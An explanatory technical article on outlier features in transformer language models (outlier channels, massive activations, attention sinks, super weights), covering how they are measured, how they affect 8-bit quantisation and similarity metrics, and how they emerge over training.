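# Outlier Features in Transformer Activations: How They Arise, What They Do, and Whether They Store Memorised Text

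## What are outlier features, and how do the different kinds differ?

Outlier features are values inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, that are far larger than the values around them. A transformer computes thousands of values for every word it processes. Most are well under 1 in size, but a few are tens, hundreds or thousands of times larger, and these appear in the same places almost regardless of what the text is about.

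Researchers use "outlier" for several different things. Some mean a dimension of the model's internal vectors whose value is large for nearly every word. Others mean a single enormous value at the first word, a lopsided attention pattern, or an unusually important weight. Findings about one kind often don't hold for another, so each kind needs its own name.

### Inside a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer of the model takes as input and adds to. Each coordinate of the residual stream is called a channel. LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, has 4,096 channels. Papers also call a channel a "dimension" or a "feature", hence the term "outlier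 feature".

Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the design that most current models share, in which every block updates the residual stream h by the same rule:

h_new = h + F(norm(h))

Here F is the block's computation and norm is normalisation. A block can only add to the stream, so if an early block writes a huge value into a channel, the value stays there until a later block writes its opposite.

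Normalisation rescales a token's vector h to a standard size before a block reads it. The common version, RMSNorm, computes √d · h / ‖h‖, where d is the number of channels and ‖h‖ is the vector's length. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average. Both usually then multiply each channel by a learned weight.

All the channels share one divisor, so a large value in one channel shrinks what the block receives from the rest. If 4,096 channels each hold 0.2, the block receives a 1 in every channel. If one channel then changes to 2,600, the block receives about 64 in that channel and about 0.005 in each of the others, although they still hold 0.2 in the residual stream.

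Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block contains several heads working in parallel, and each head computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token i should draw on token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key, divides it by the square root of the head's width, and gets a score s_j. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

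w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The weights are positive and sum to 1, and the head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. The exponential turns modest differences in score into large differences in weight. If one token out of ten scores 5 and the other nine score 0, the token that scores 5 gets 94% of the attention. In a model that generates text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every later token can therefore attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself.

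Feed-forward blocks process each token separately. They expand the token's vector into a wider set of internal units, typically three or four times the number of channels, then map it back to the original width with a matrix called the down-projection. Each entry of that matrix links one internal unit to one channel.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for each possible next token. Perplexity measures how good those probabilities are. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and comparing them shows when an outlier appeared.

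### Four kinds of outlier

The table below shows invented residual stream values at one middle layer for a five-token text. The values are realistic in size, but the table combines features of different models.

| Token | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Channel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | −0.1 | −60 | 2,600 | 0.3 |
| cat | −0.3 | 0.2 | −45 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| sat | 0.1 | −0.4 | −51 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
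| on | 0.2 | 0.3 | −35 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| mats | −0.2 | 0.1 | −52 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Channel 3 is an **outlier channel**. It is unusually large at most tokens, so it looks like a tall column. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave the classic description in *LLM.int8()*. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 extreme values for a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six channels. The values in nearly every such channel are either always positive or always negative.

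LLaDA-8B has a very clear example of an outlier channel. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right as most models do. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that one of its channels is up to five times as large as the next largest outlier and stays high at every position in the text. Outlier channels are also called outlier features, outlier dimensions or residual sinks.

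The 2,600 in the top row is a **massive activation**, which is one extreme value at one token and one channel. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. At a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, they found values of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, where the median was 0.2. All four were in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the massive activations were in channels 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token.

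Massive activations depend little on the content of the text. Over 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Which token comes first also makes little difference. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and in each model at least 98.4% of the items produced massive activations there.

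An **attention sink** is a token, usually the first, that receives most of a head's attention regardless of the token's meaning. The table above shows the contents of the residual stream, so it does not show attention sinks, which appear in the weights that heads assign to tokens. These weights can be shown in a grid with tokens along both sides, where each row shows how one token spreads its attention. The sink is also a column in this grid, because almost every row puts most of its weight there.

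Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named the phenomenon and traced it to softmax. Attention weights must sum to 1, so when a head has no strong match among the earlier tokens, its weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is always available. They also tested whether the meaning of the first tokens matters. When LLaMA2-13B could draw only on the most recent 1,024 tokens of a long book, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020 brought perplexity down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the benefit came from the tokens' position rather than their meaning.

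A **super weight** is a single weight that creates a massive activation and whose removal destroys a model's output. It is a parameter, fixed after training, whereas the numbers in the table are computed again for each text. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one such weight in Llama-7B to zero, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. Zeroing 7,000 other very large weights left it at 69%. When they removed the super weight but restored the massive activation, accuracy recovered only to about 50%, so the loss of that activation explains only part of the damage.

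The super weight in LLaMA2-7B is an entry of a down-projection that links internal unit 7890 to channel 2533. In the 13B model, it links unit 7678 to channel 4743. Sun and colleagues had found massive activations in both channels, so the super weights cause the activations they observed.

Super weights are less universal than the early results suggested. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing the weights at the top-magnitude positions did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it. Yet Qwen's largest weights are bigger than those of OLMo-1B, which does depend on its super weights. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to which weights are critical, though Qwen and Gemma could still have a super weight elsewhere.

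### Evidence that the kinds are separate

Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations were the same as outlier channels. They searched for outlier channels in LLaMA2 7B and 13B using the definition from Dettmers and colleagues, which requires a channel to have large values in enough layers and at enough tokens. They found 10 outlier channels in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which was a massive-activation channel.

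This result follows partly from the definitions, since a channel that is enormous at one token out of 4,096 and ordinary at the others cannot qualify as an outlier channel, however extreme its peak. But the check also shows that the massive-activation channels in these two models are in fact ordinary at the other tokens, which is not true of at least one other model.

The exception appears in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares four recent open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers ran the same texts through each model, recorded the attention weights and the residual stream at every layer, and averaged over layers. They then sorted the channels by average size so that any outlier channels would appear together at one edge of the plot.

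| Model | Attention sink | Massive activations | Outlier channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Yes, at the first token | Yes, above 1,000 in channels 1806 and 1423 | Yes, channel 1423 |
| Qwen3-Next | Weaker | None prominent; largest value 38.5 | Yes, channel 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | Not on real tokens | None | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Channel 1423 of Qwen3-235B has large values at most tokens and also a massive activation at the first token. The clean separation between outlier channels and massive activations in LLaMA2 therefore doesn't hold in every model. The two terms are best understood as descriptions of patterns, both of which can occur in the same channel.

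The two middle rows show that outlier channels can persist without massive activations. Qwen3-Next has a gate in its attention blocks, a learned multiplier that can turn a head's output down. GPT-OSS has a learned sink built into its softmax, an extra slot that can absorb attention in place of a real token. With these additions, the massive activations disappeared from both models, but the outlier channels stayed. Qiu and colleagues found the same in a model they trained with linear attention, which has no softmax.

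The two middle rows also show that Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS do not fit the pattern of a handful of coordinates with extreme values concentrated at a single token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports this pattern in "every model examined so far", a common overstatement, though it was a fair summary of the models that most groups had studied.

Massive activations and attention sinks are harder to distinguish because they usually occur on the same tokens. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that about 95% of extreme activations in LLaMA2-7B fell on tokens that also drew extreme attention. They divide outliers into activation, weight and attention outliers, and describe how large weights produce large activations, which in turn attract attention. Their taxonomy is useful for understanding that sequence, but it omits outlier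 channels entirely because they count a value as an outlier only if it exceeds the average by a factor of 1,000.

Massive activations help to create attention sinks in ordinary models, but sinks can also form without them, so the two are distinct phenomena despite the 95% match. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink ratio, a measure of how common attention sinks are, was 46.0%. One variant normalised the output of each block and restricted normalisation of the attention input to queries and keys. Its largest activation was only 92, yet its sink ratio was 42.0% and its perplexity was 10.0, against 10.1 for the standard design.

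### From BERT to 8-bit inference

The first reports came in 2021 from studies of much smaller models. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) examined BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, and several of its relatives. Two of BERT-base's 768 channels, numbers 308 and 381, had abnormally large normalisation weights in layer after layer. Disabling them badly damaged the model. A similar effect appeared in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that writes from left to right.

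A few months later, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found outliers while studying cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors are. *All Bark and No Bite* reports that one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated this measure in GPT-2, BERT and two other models. In the final layer of XLNet, one channel averaged 180 while the others averaged about −0.08. In each of the two layers before it, a single channel supplied at least 99% of the expected similarity between two random tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with identifying the phenomenon first, although *BERT Busters* appeared earlier in the same year.

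These early findings do not fit neatly into the later categories. Qiu and colleagues consider the BERT outliers to be largely massive activations, but Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormal values in the affected channels at up to 95% of tokens, which looks much more like a tall column. Timkey and van Schijndel found that their rogue dimensions were strongly correlated with a token's position and with punctuation, which looks more like massive activations. Nobody had drawn the distinction in 2021, so it is risky to apply it to papers from that year.

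Outliers became a practical problem in 2022, when engineers tried to run large models with 8-bit numbers. Models normally use 16 bits or more for each number, so 8-bit storage roughly halves the memory they need. This conversion is called quantisation. Its simplest form multiplies every value by 127 divided by the largest absolute value, then rounds the result to a whole number between −127 and 127. The largest absolute value therefore determines how coarsely all the other values are rounded.

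Suppose the largest value is 60, roughly the size Dettmers gives for outliers in a 13-billion-parameter model in a blog post about the 8-bit work. The steps are then 60/127, or about 0.47, apart. A typical value of 0.2 is less than half a step from zero, so it rounds to zero. If the largest value were 2, the steps would be about 0.016 apart and 0.2 would barely change. The blog post gives an example of a ten-number vector with an outlier of −67. After conversion to 8 bits and back, −0.10, −0.23 and 0.08 all become 0, while −0.28, −0.29, −0.38 and −0.53 all become −0.53.

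Giving each token its own scale limits the damage from an extreme value to that token's row of the table. This helps with a massive activation, which affects one or a few rows, but does little about an outlier channel, which runs through nearly every row. In the experiments of Dettmers and colleagues, a 13B model had a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision and 19.08 with the simplest 8-bit method. Using a separate scale for each row reduced the 8-bit perplexity only to 16.49. They restored it to 12.45 by multiplying the few outlier channels in 16 bits and leaving more than 99.9% of the values in 8 bits.

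Massive activations cause a separate problem when many values share a scale. With a maximum of 2,600, the quantisation steps are more than 20 apart, and even the −35 in the table would be rounded to −41. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats them as a different quantisation hazard from outlier channels. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) traces this line of research back to these failures of low-precision inference, and dates the narrower idea of a massive activation to 2024.

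Researchers still disagree about why trained models have outliers. Outliers might store memorised material, rescale the other values, or be a by-product of how developers train models. Qiu argues that they rescale other values in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model without the usual outliers after replacing the standard optimiser, which supports the by-product explanation.

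## How are outliers detected and tracked?

Researchers detect outliers in two ways. Some set a threshold and count the values above it. Others measure how unevenly a vector's size is spread over its channels and track that measurement through training. The same model can have outliers by one method but not by the other.

### Fixed thresholds

Dettmers and colleagues define an outlier channel as one that reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the tokens.

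LLM.int8() chose the 6.0 threshold by experiment: once every channel with a value of 6 or more was kept in 16 bits, 8-bit conversion stopped harming perplexity. The minimum percentages of layers and tokens have no theoretical basis. They were set so that the paper's smallest model would have exactly one outlier channel. The smallest GPT-2 just meets both minimums, with one outlier channel that appears in 25% of layers and at 6% of tokens.

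Values measured at different points in the model are also not directly comparable, so a 6.0 in the vectors Dettmers and colleagues studied is not equivalent to a 6.0 in the residual stream. They measured the inputs to the attention projections and to the first matrix of the feed-forward block. In most current models, many of these inputs have just been through RMSNorm, which limits the magnitude of each value to √d before the learned weights apply, where d is the number of channels. For a model with 4,096 channels, that limit is 64.

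Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least or around 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. The word "around" leaves room for judgement. They count only four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, although the fifth-largest value is 156.9, about 785 times the median.

The threshold of 100 also misses outliers in small models, which show the same pattern at lower values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* therefore drops the threshold and selects the channel with the largest activation at the sink token, in the layer where the max-to-median ratio is highest. This method always returns a channel, even in a model without outliers, so it needs a second measure to check whether that channel is an outlier.

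Another rule flags any channel whose variance across tokens is at least five times the average variance of all channels. It misses a channel that holds exactly 50 at every token, because that channel has no variance. The result also depends on the length of the text. In the five-token table in the previous section, the single value of 2,600 gives channel 4 a variance of about 1.08 million. If the model has 4,096 channels and those not in the table are ordinary, this raises the average variance to about 264 and the threshold to about 1,320. Channel 3, the real outlier channel, has a variance of only 69, so the rule misses it. In a text of 2,000 tokens, the one extreme value would affect the variance much less, the threshold would fall to about 4.5, and both channels would be flagged.

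### Several measures on one vector

Consider a token with eight channels:

0.2, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4, −0.2, 0.3, −0.1, 40

An activation of 40 is clearly an outlier when the median magnitude is 0.25, but it meets neither criterion for a massive activation. It is below 100, and it is only 160 times the median, while the rule requires a ratio of about 1,000. Many researchers prefer continuous measures for this reason.

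The figure of 160 is the max-to-median ratio, one of two measures that He, Noci and colleagues (2024) use in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. They argue that a measure should not depend on a model's architecture or the overall size of its activations, because the relative differences between channels cause the trouble in low precision.

Researchers usually compute the ratio for each token and then average over tokens, which works for outlier channels but hides massive activations. If one token in 2,048 has a ratio of 13,000 and the others have a ratio of 5, the average is only about 11. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* computes the ratio at the sink token alone, so its ratios are not interchangeable with ratios averaged over tokens.

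The other measure of He and colleagues is a form of kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values dominate. Let x_ij be the value of channel j at token i, with n tokens and d channels. They first compute the typical size of each channel:

s_j = √( (1/n) Σ_i x_ij² )

They then compare the fourth powers of those sizes with the squares:

Kurt = [ (1/d) Σ_j s_j⁴ ] / [ (1/d) Σ_j s_j² ]²

The result is 1 if all channels are equally large and approaches d if one channel dominates. The eight-channel vector scores 7.996 out of a possible 8. Unlike textbook kurtosis, this version doesn't subtract the average first, but He and colleagues found that doing so made no qualitative difference.

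That score would be almost exactly the same for an outlier of 4,000 as for one of 40. The formula also averages over tokens before it compares channels, so a massive activation of 2,600 at one token in 2,048 gives its channel a typical size of 57, about the same as an outlier channel that stays near −50 throughout. Kurtosis can therefore be used to detect that channel sizes are uneven, but not to tell which kind of outlier is responsible.

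Root-mean-square size (RMS), √( (1/d) Σ_j x_j² ), measures the whole token. Here it is 14.1, nearly all of which comes from the outlier value of 40. RMSNorm divides by the RMS, so after normalisation the outlier becomes 2.83 and the value 0.2 becomes 0.014. RMS matters for training because it controls how strongly normalisation weakens the gradients that reach a token, as a later section explains.

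Isolation measures whether the leading channels form a separate group. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* ranks the channel magnitudes at the sink token and takes the largest ratio between neighbours in the ranking. In the example, this is 40 divided by 0.4, or 100. If a second channel held 35, the largest ratio would be 35 divided by 0.4, or 87.5, and the leading group would have two channels. An isolation near 1 means that the magnitudes decrease smoothly and no channel stands apart. Pythia-410m, from a family of open models released with about 150 training checkpoints each, has an isolation of about 17 at the end of training.

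Isolation should be computed only at the top of the ranking. Among thousands of channels, the two smallest values might be 0.001 and 0.00001, and their ratio of 100 would not indicate an outlier.

### A rising ratio with a shrinking outlier

The max-to-median ratio has a trap. Suppose that training continues, the outlier falls from 40 to 30, and every other value halves.

| Measure | Before | After |
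|---|---|---|
| Largest magnitude | 40 | 30 |
| Median magnitude | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Max-to-median ratio | 160 | 240 |
| Root-mean-square size | 14.1 | 10.6 |
| Isolation | 100 | 150 |
| Kurtosis | 7.996 | 7.998 |
| Outlier after normalisation | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| First channel after normalisation | 0.014 | 0.009 |

The ratio rises by 50% even though the outlier shrinks by 25%. A researcher who plotted only the ratio would conclude that the outlier was still growing.

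*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* tracked a model with 51 million parameters over 40,000 training steps. At layer 5, the ratio of the massive activation to the median rose throughout training, reaching about 400. The massive activation itself peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but the ratio kept rising because the median fell faster.

The ratio still correctly shows that the outlier has become more dominant relative to the other channels. In the last two rows of the table, the next block receives the same outlier as before but a weaker signal from the other channels. Plotting the ratio together with the largest magnitude and the median avoids mistaking the ratio for a measure of absolute size.

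### Measuring attention heads

Attention sinks and high-gain heads need their own measures. High-gain heads have scores large enough to put most of their attention on one or a few tokens. The standard measure of sinks comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, they average the attention weight that the first token receives from every token in the text, including itself. A head counts as having a sink if this average exceeds 0.3, and the sink rate is the percentage of all heads in the model that have one.

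Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled reason for setting the threshold at 0.3. They chose it because it is strict and because the resulting sink rate changes relatively little with the length of the text. They still fix the length at 64 tokens because short texts raise the average weight on the first token. That token always gives itself a weight of 1, and the next few tokens have few others to attend to. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token an average weight of 0.07 over 64 tokens, but 0.34 over eight tokens, enough to count as a sink. Sink rates from different papers are comparable only if the threshold and the length match.

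The kind of text can matter even more. Gu and colleagues measured sink rates of 92% for LLaMA2-7B and 99% for LLaMA3-8B on natural text. The rates were still about 90% and 91% on random tokens, but both fell to zero when a single token was repeated 64 times. In these models position enters only through the attention scores, so identical tokens have identical residual streams. All 64 tokens then have massive activations, and attention spreads out among them.

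A threshold also discards information. If a head's average rises from 0.31 to 0.9, the sink rate doesn't change. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen and Yao, 2026) therefore reports the average weight alongside the rate. It also reports the average of the squared weights, which can distinguish cases that have the same average weight. If every token gives the sink half its attention, the average weight is 0.5 and the average squared weight is 0.25. If half the tokens give the sink all their attention and the rest give it none, both averages are 0.5.

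The usual measure for high-gain heads is the maximum attention score, the largest value of q_i · k_j / √d_h for any pair of tokens, where d_h is the head's width. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes earlier findings that this maximum can grow steadily during training, often almost linearly, until attention becomes too sharply peaked and the gradients spike.

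However, a head can have a large maximum attention score without concentrating its attention. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a head that scores every token at 100 attends to them all equally. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, removes this ambiguity by subtracting each row's average score, which leaves the attention weights unchanged.

Lee also proposes a cheaper measure based on keys alone, here called key-norm concentration:

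μ_K = L · max_j ‖k_j‖² / Σ_j ‖k_j‖²

The measure equals 1 if all keys have the same length and L, the number of tokens, if only one key has nonzero length. Across 5,888 heads in 16 models with up to 7 billion parameters, Lee found a mean of 1.5. The value was at most 5 in 99.8% of the heads, and the largest, 26, came from OPT-350m, a model with documented training instabilities. Lee suggests 5 as a warning level during training but has not yet tested it in a live run.

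Key-norm concentration probably does not detect attention sinks. Lee expects a head that fixes its attention on one position to have an unusually long key there. But in LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is much shorter than the others. It attracts attention because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, and key-norm concentration ignores direction. In Lee's own data, one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B has a strong sink: the first token's score is 6.1 above the row average, compared with 1.5 for a token's score with itself. Yet key-norm concentration in the LLaMA family averages only 1.49, about the same as in models with random weights. The measure may still detect a different fault, in which one key grows far longer than the rest.

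### Monitoring heads during training

Developers of large models monitor the maximum attention score during training, because a head whose scores grow too large can ruin an expensive run. The best-known example is QK-Clip, which Moonshot AI used to train the 1-trillion-parameter model described in its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). It trained the model with a variant of Muon, an optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) that helps a model learn efficiently from each token but tends to make attention scores grow uncontrollably.

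After each update, QK-Clip checks each head separately. If a head's maximum score S_max exceeds a threshold τ, QK-Clip multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(τ / S_max) (*Read on Kimi-K2*, 2025). With a threshold of 100 and a maximum of 400, both sets of weights shrink by half. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so the maximum falls to 100. Kimi's announcement gives a more general form, in which the correction can be split unequally between queries and keys.

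Moonshot used a threshold of 100, according to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a set of Chinese lecture notes on the Kimi K2 report. In a mid-sized test run with Muon and no clipping, scores had quickly passed 1,000. In the full run, 12.7% of heads triggered the clip at least once during the first 70,000 steps, and after that every head stayed below the threshold. Moonshot reports that it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss, though we can't tell from one successful run what would have happened without the clip.

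Each head has to be monitored separately. If a layer has 12 heads with maximum scores of 20 and one jumps to 200, the layer's average rises only to 35. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) applies a separate limit to each head because a measure taken over a whole layer reacts too slowly when one head changes abruptly. Separate limits also avoid correcting the other 11 heads unnecessarily.

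Infrequent readings can also delay detection. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) describes QK-Guard, a monitor that takes readings only at scheduled evaluations and starts normalising each head's queries and keys once a reading crosses a threshold. In one run of a 350-million-parameter model, the reading was below the threshold at one evaluation and had reached 278 by the next, at step 700. The reading that triggers an alarm can therefore be far above the threshold, and it cannot be used to tell when the trouble began.

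For clipping, the same paper uses an upper bound on the scores instead of computing every score. No score can exceed the length of the longest query times the length of the longest key, divided by √d_h. Checking this bound takes little compute and never misses a large score, but it can give false positives because the longest query and the longest key may point in different directions.

### A procedure for tracking outliers

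Measuring consistently avoids most of the difficulties above. A sound procedure has six parts, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* followed most of them.

1. Use the same probe text every time. The researchers ran the same 24 sequences of 512 tokens at every measurement, so that no change could come from the text. Repetitive text is unsuitable, given what it does to sink rates.
2. Measure often. They recorded activations every 50 steps and saved full checkpoints every 500. In the small model that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so widely spaced checkpoints would skip over the transition.
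3. Record every layer. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, so a measurement at the last layer alone would misjudge them.
4. Find the sink token by looking for the largest activations. It is usually the first token, but in some training runs it is another one.
5. Save the full ranking of channels, with their numbers. In the 51-million-parameter model the lead passed from channel 221 to 308 and then to 207. A plot of the maximum alone would have joined three channels into one curve.
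6. Repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and other chance elements of a run. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their seed have no top-three sink channel in common. Channel numbers therefore mean nothing across runs, while sizes and counts can be compared.

### How outliers distort similarity

Outliers can also corrupt measurements that have nothing to do with them. The most common case is cosine similarity:

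cos(u, v) = Σ_j u_j v_j / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Each channel contributes one term to the sum, so it is easy to see which channels matter. Compare the eight-channel vector above with a second token:

−0.1, 0.2, 0.3, −0.4, 0.1, 0.2, −0.3, 38

The two tokens are mildly opposed on the first seven channels, with a similarity of −0.32, but including the eighth channel raises their similarity to 0.9996.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In the final layer of GPT-2, the average similarity was 0.885, and three of the 768 channels accounted for 97% of it. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older systems that give each word one fixed vector, no channel accounted for more than about a tenth of the similarity.

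In some layers, the ranking of which words are alike depends mostly on one to three outlier channels. If these channels raised every pair's similarity by the same amount, the average would be higher but the ranking would not change. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by deleting the dominant channels and checking how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. After one channel was deleted, the new similarities explained only 3% of the original variation in XLNet's final layer and 5% in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% after one deletion and 23% after three.

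The remedy is to standardise. For each channel, subtract its mean over a large sample of tokens and divide by its standard deviation:

z_j = (x_j − μ_j) / σ_j

Suppose the eighth channel has a mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 2, and the others have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns the 40 and the 38 into 0.5 and −0.5, about the same size as the other values, and the similarity of the two tokens drops from 0.9996 to −0.34. Subtracting the mean alone would give −0.79, because the eighth channel would still outweigh the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel likewise found that subtracting the mean brought little improvement in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

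They then compared the models' similarity scores for word pairs with human ratings from four datasets. Standardising improved the match in every layer of all four models except the early layers of BERT. The late layers then did about as well as the middle ones, which shows that they retain information about word meaning. Researchers had thought that the last layers lose this information, because similarities there matched human judgement poorly before standardising.

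Massive activations can distort standardisation, so it is safer to leave out the sink tokens before computing the means and standard deviations. A single value of 2,600 in a sample of 2,048 tokens gives its channel a standard deviation of about 57, and dividing by 57 shrinks the channel's values at every other token to nearly zero.

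## When do outliers appear, over training and with model size?

A newly initialised transformer has no outliers. They appear early, usually within the first tenth of training, and keep changing until the end. Larger models tend to have larger outliers, but design and training choices can matter more than size.

### The first few thousand steps

Much of the evidence on timing comes from the Pythia models. The research group EleutherAI trained them and saved each one at step 0, at powers of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) studied nine of these models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and found no massive activations at step 0. By the last step, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the smallest model, 2,350 times in the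 1.4B model and 3,200 times in the largest.

Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), a blog post from an AI safety company, had already tracked the largest residual stream values in the smaller Pythia models. These values rose quickly, peaked and then slowly declined. In a 125-million-parameter model, they peaked later and declined more gradually than in a smaller one. The first few blocks never developed outliers, and the outliers in the last block had almost disappeared by the end of training.

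Outlier channels develop similarly during training. In *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization with Activation Regularization*, Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran each checkpoint on the same 500,000 tokens. They counted a channel as an outlier if its average magnitude was more than six times the average for the whole input. Outlier channels appeared early and quickly became numerous, then their share gradually fell and levelled off. Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, another open model with public checkpoints, also developed outliers early, though OLMo's took longer.

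The later fall may come partly from the counting rule, because a few very large channels raise the average and therefore the threshold. If 20 of 1,920 channels reach 100 times the ordinary size, the average roughly doubles, and a channel must be about 12 times the ordinary size to count. A channel that stayed at eight times the ordinary size would then drop out of the count.

Nrusimha and colleagues also found that the values in an ordinary channel had a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero, while the outlier channels had means far from zero. The outlier channels therefore differed from ordinary ones more by a shift than by a wider spread. The researchers suggest that this is why quantisation methods that shift channels as well as rescaling them do better than methods that only rescale.

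Attention sinks also form early. Gu and colleagues trained a model of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps. Sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew stronger. By the end, 18% of heads had one. A smaller learning rate, which makes each update smaller, delayed the sinks. It also left them weaker, even when the researchers trained for longer to compensate. Changing only the batch size, the amount of text per update, had no effect.

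Even with enough updates, sinks form only if the model trains on enough distinct text. Gu and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed and cut the distinct text from 5 billion tokens to as little as 50 million. The sinks disappeared when there was too little text, and a control described in a later section suggests that overfitting was not the reason.

### A curve for the whole run

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that one formula fits the growth of massive activations in all 188 layers of the nine Pythia models. It describes the max-to-median ratio at training step t:

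f(t) = A · e^(−λx) · log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

The logarithm makes the ratio grow, quickly at first and then more slowly. The exponential makes it decline. Each layer has its own values for the five parameters:

- A sets the height of the curve.
- λ sets how soon the decline overtakes the growth.
- γ converts training steps into the curve's own time, x.
- t₀ sets the point on the curve at which training begins.
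- K is the level that the ratio would eventually approach.

The curve peaks where λ · x · log(x) = 1. Suppose A = 300, K = 10, γ = 0.0001 and t₀ = 1. With λ = 0.1, the ratio starts at 10, peaks at about 305 near step 47,000 and falls to about 187 by step 143,000. With λ = 0.01 and the other values unchanged, the ratio is about 712 at step 143,000 and still rising toward a peak near step 285,000.

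Both shapes occur in Pythia. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, the ratio typically peaks within the first 60,000 steps and then declines. In the middle layers, which have the largest massive activations, it climbs roughly logarithmically and is still rising when training ends. This pattern is clearest in models with at least 410 million parameters.

The ratio can rise while the outlier shrinks, as it did in the 51-million-parameter model of *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, so the rising ratios are consistent with Conjecture's finding that the largest values decline. In that model, all 98 sizeable channels in layer 2 and 382 of the 398 in layer 5 rose and then declined. Larger channels tended to peak later. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, drives much of this turnover, as the next section explains.

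The formula fits very well, with a mean R² of 0.984. R² is the share of variation a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. A simpler three-parameter curve fits worse, with a mean R² between 0.63 and 0.98 depending on the model. The same formula fits the 51-million-parameter model with an R² of 0.999.

The researchers fitted each curve to at least 27 checkpoints from across training and did not test whether the early checkpoints predict the later ones, so the good fits do not show that the formula can forecast a run. Under the formula, the ratio eventually falls back to K for any positive λ. The middle layers show no such fall, so their peak times and values of K are extrapolations. The paper also suggests that the curves become more regular as models grow, but one of its tables lists the lowest average fit, 0.931, for the 14M model and another lists it for the 160M model. Nobody has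 yet derived the formula from a theory of training.

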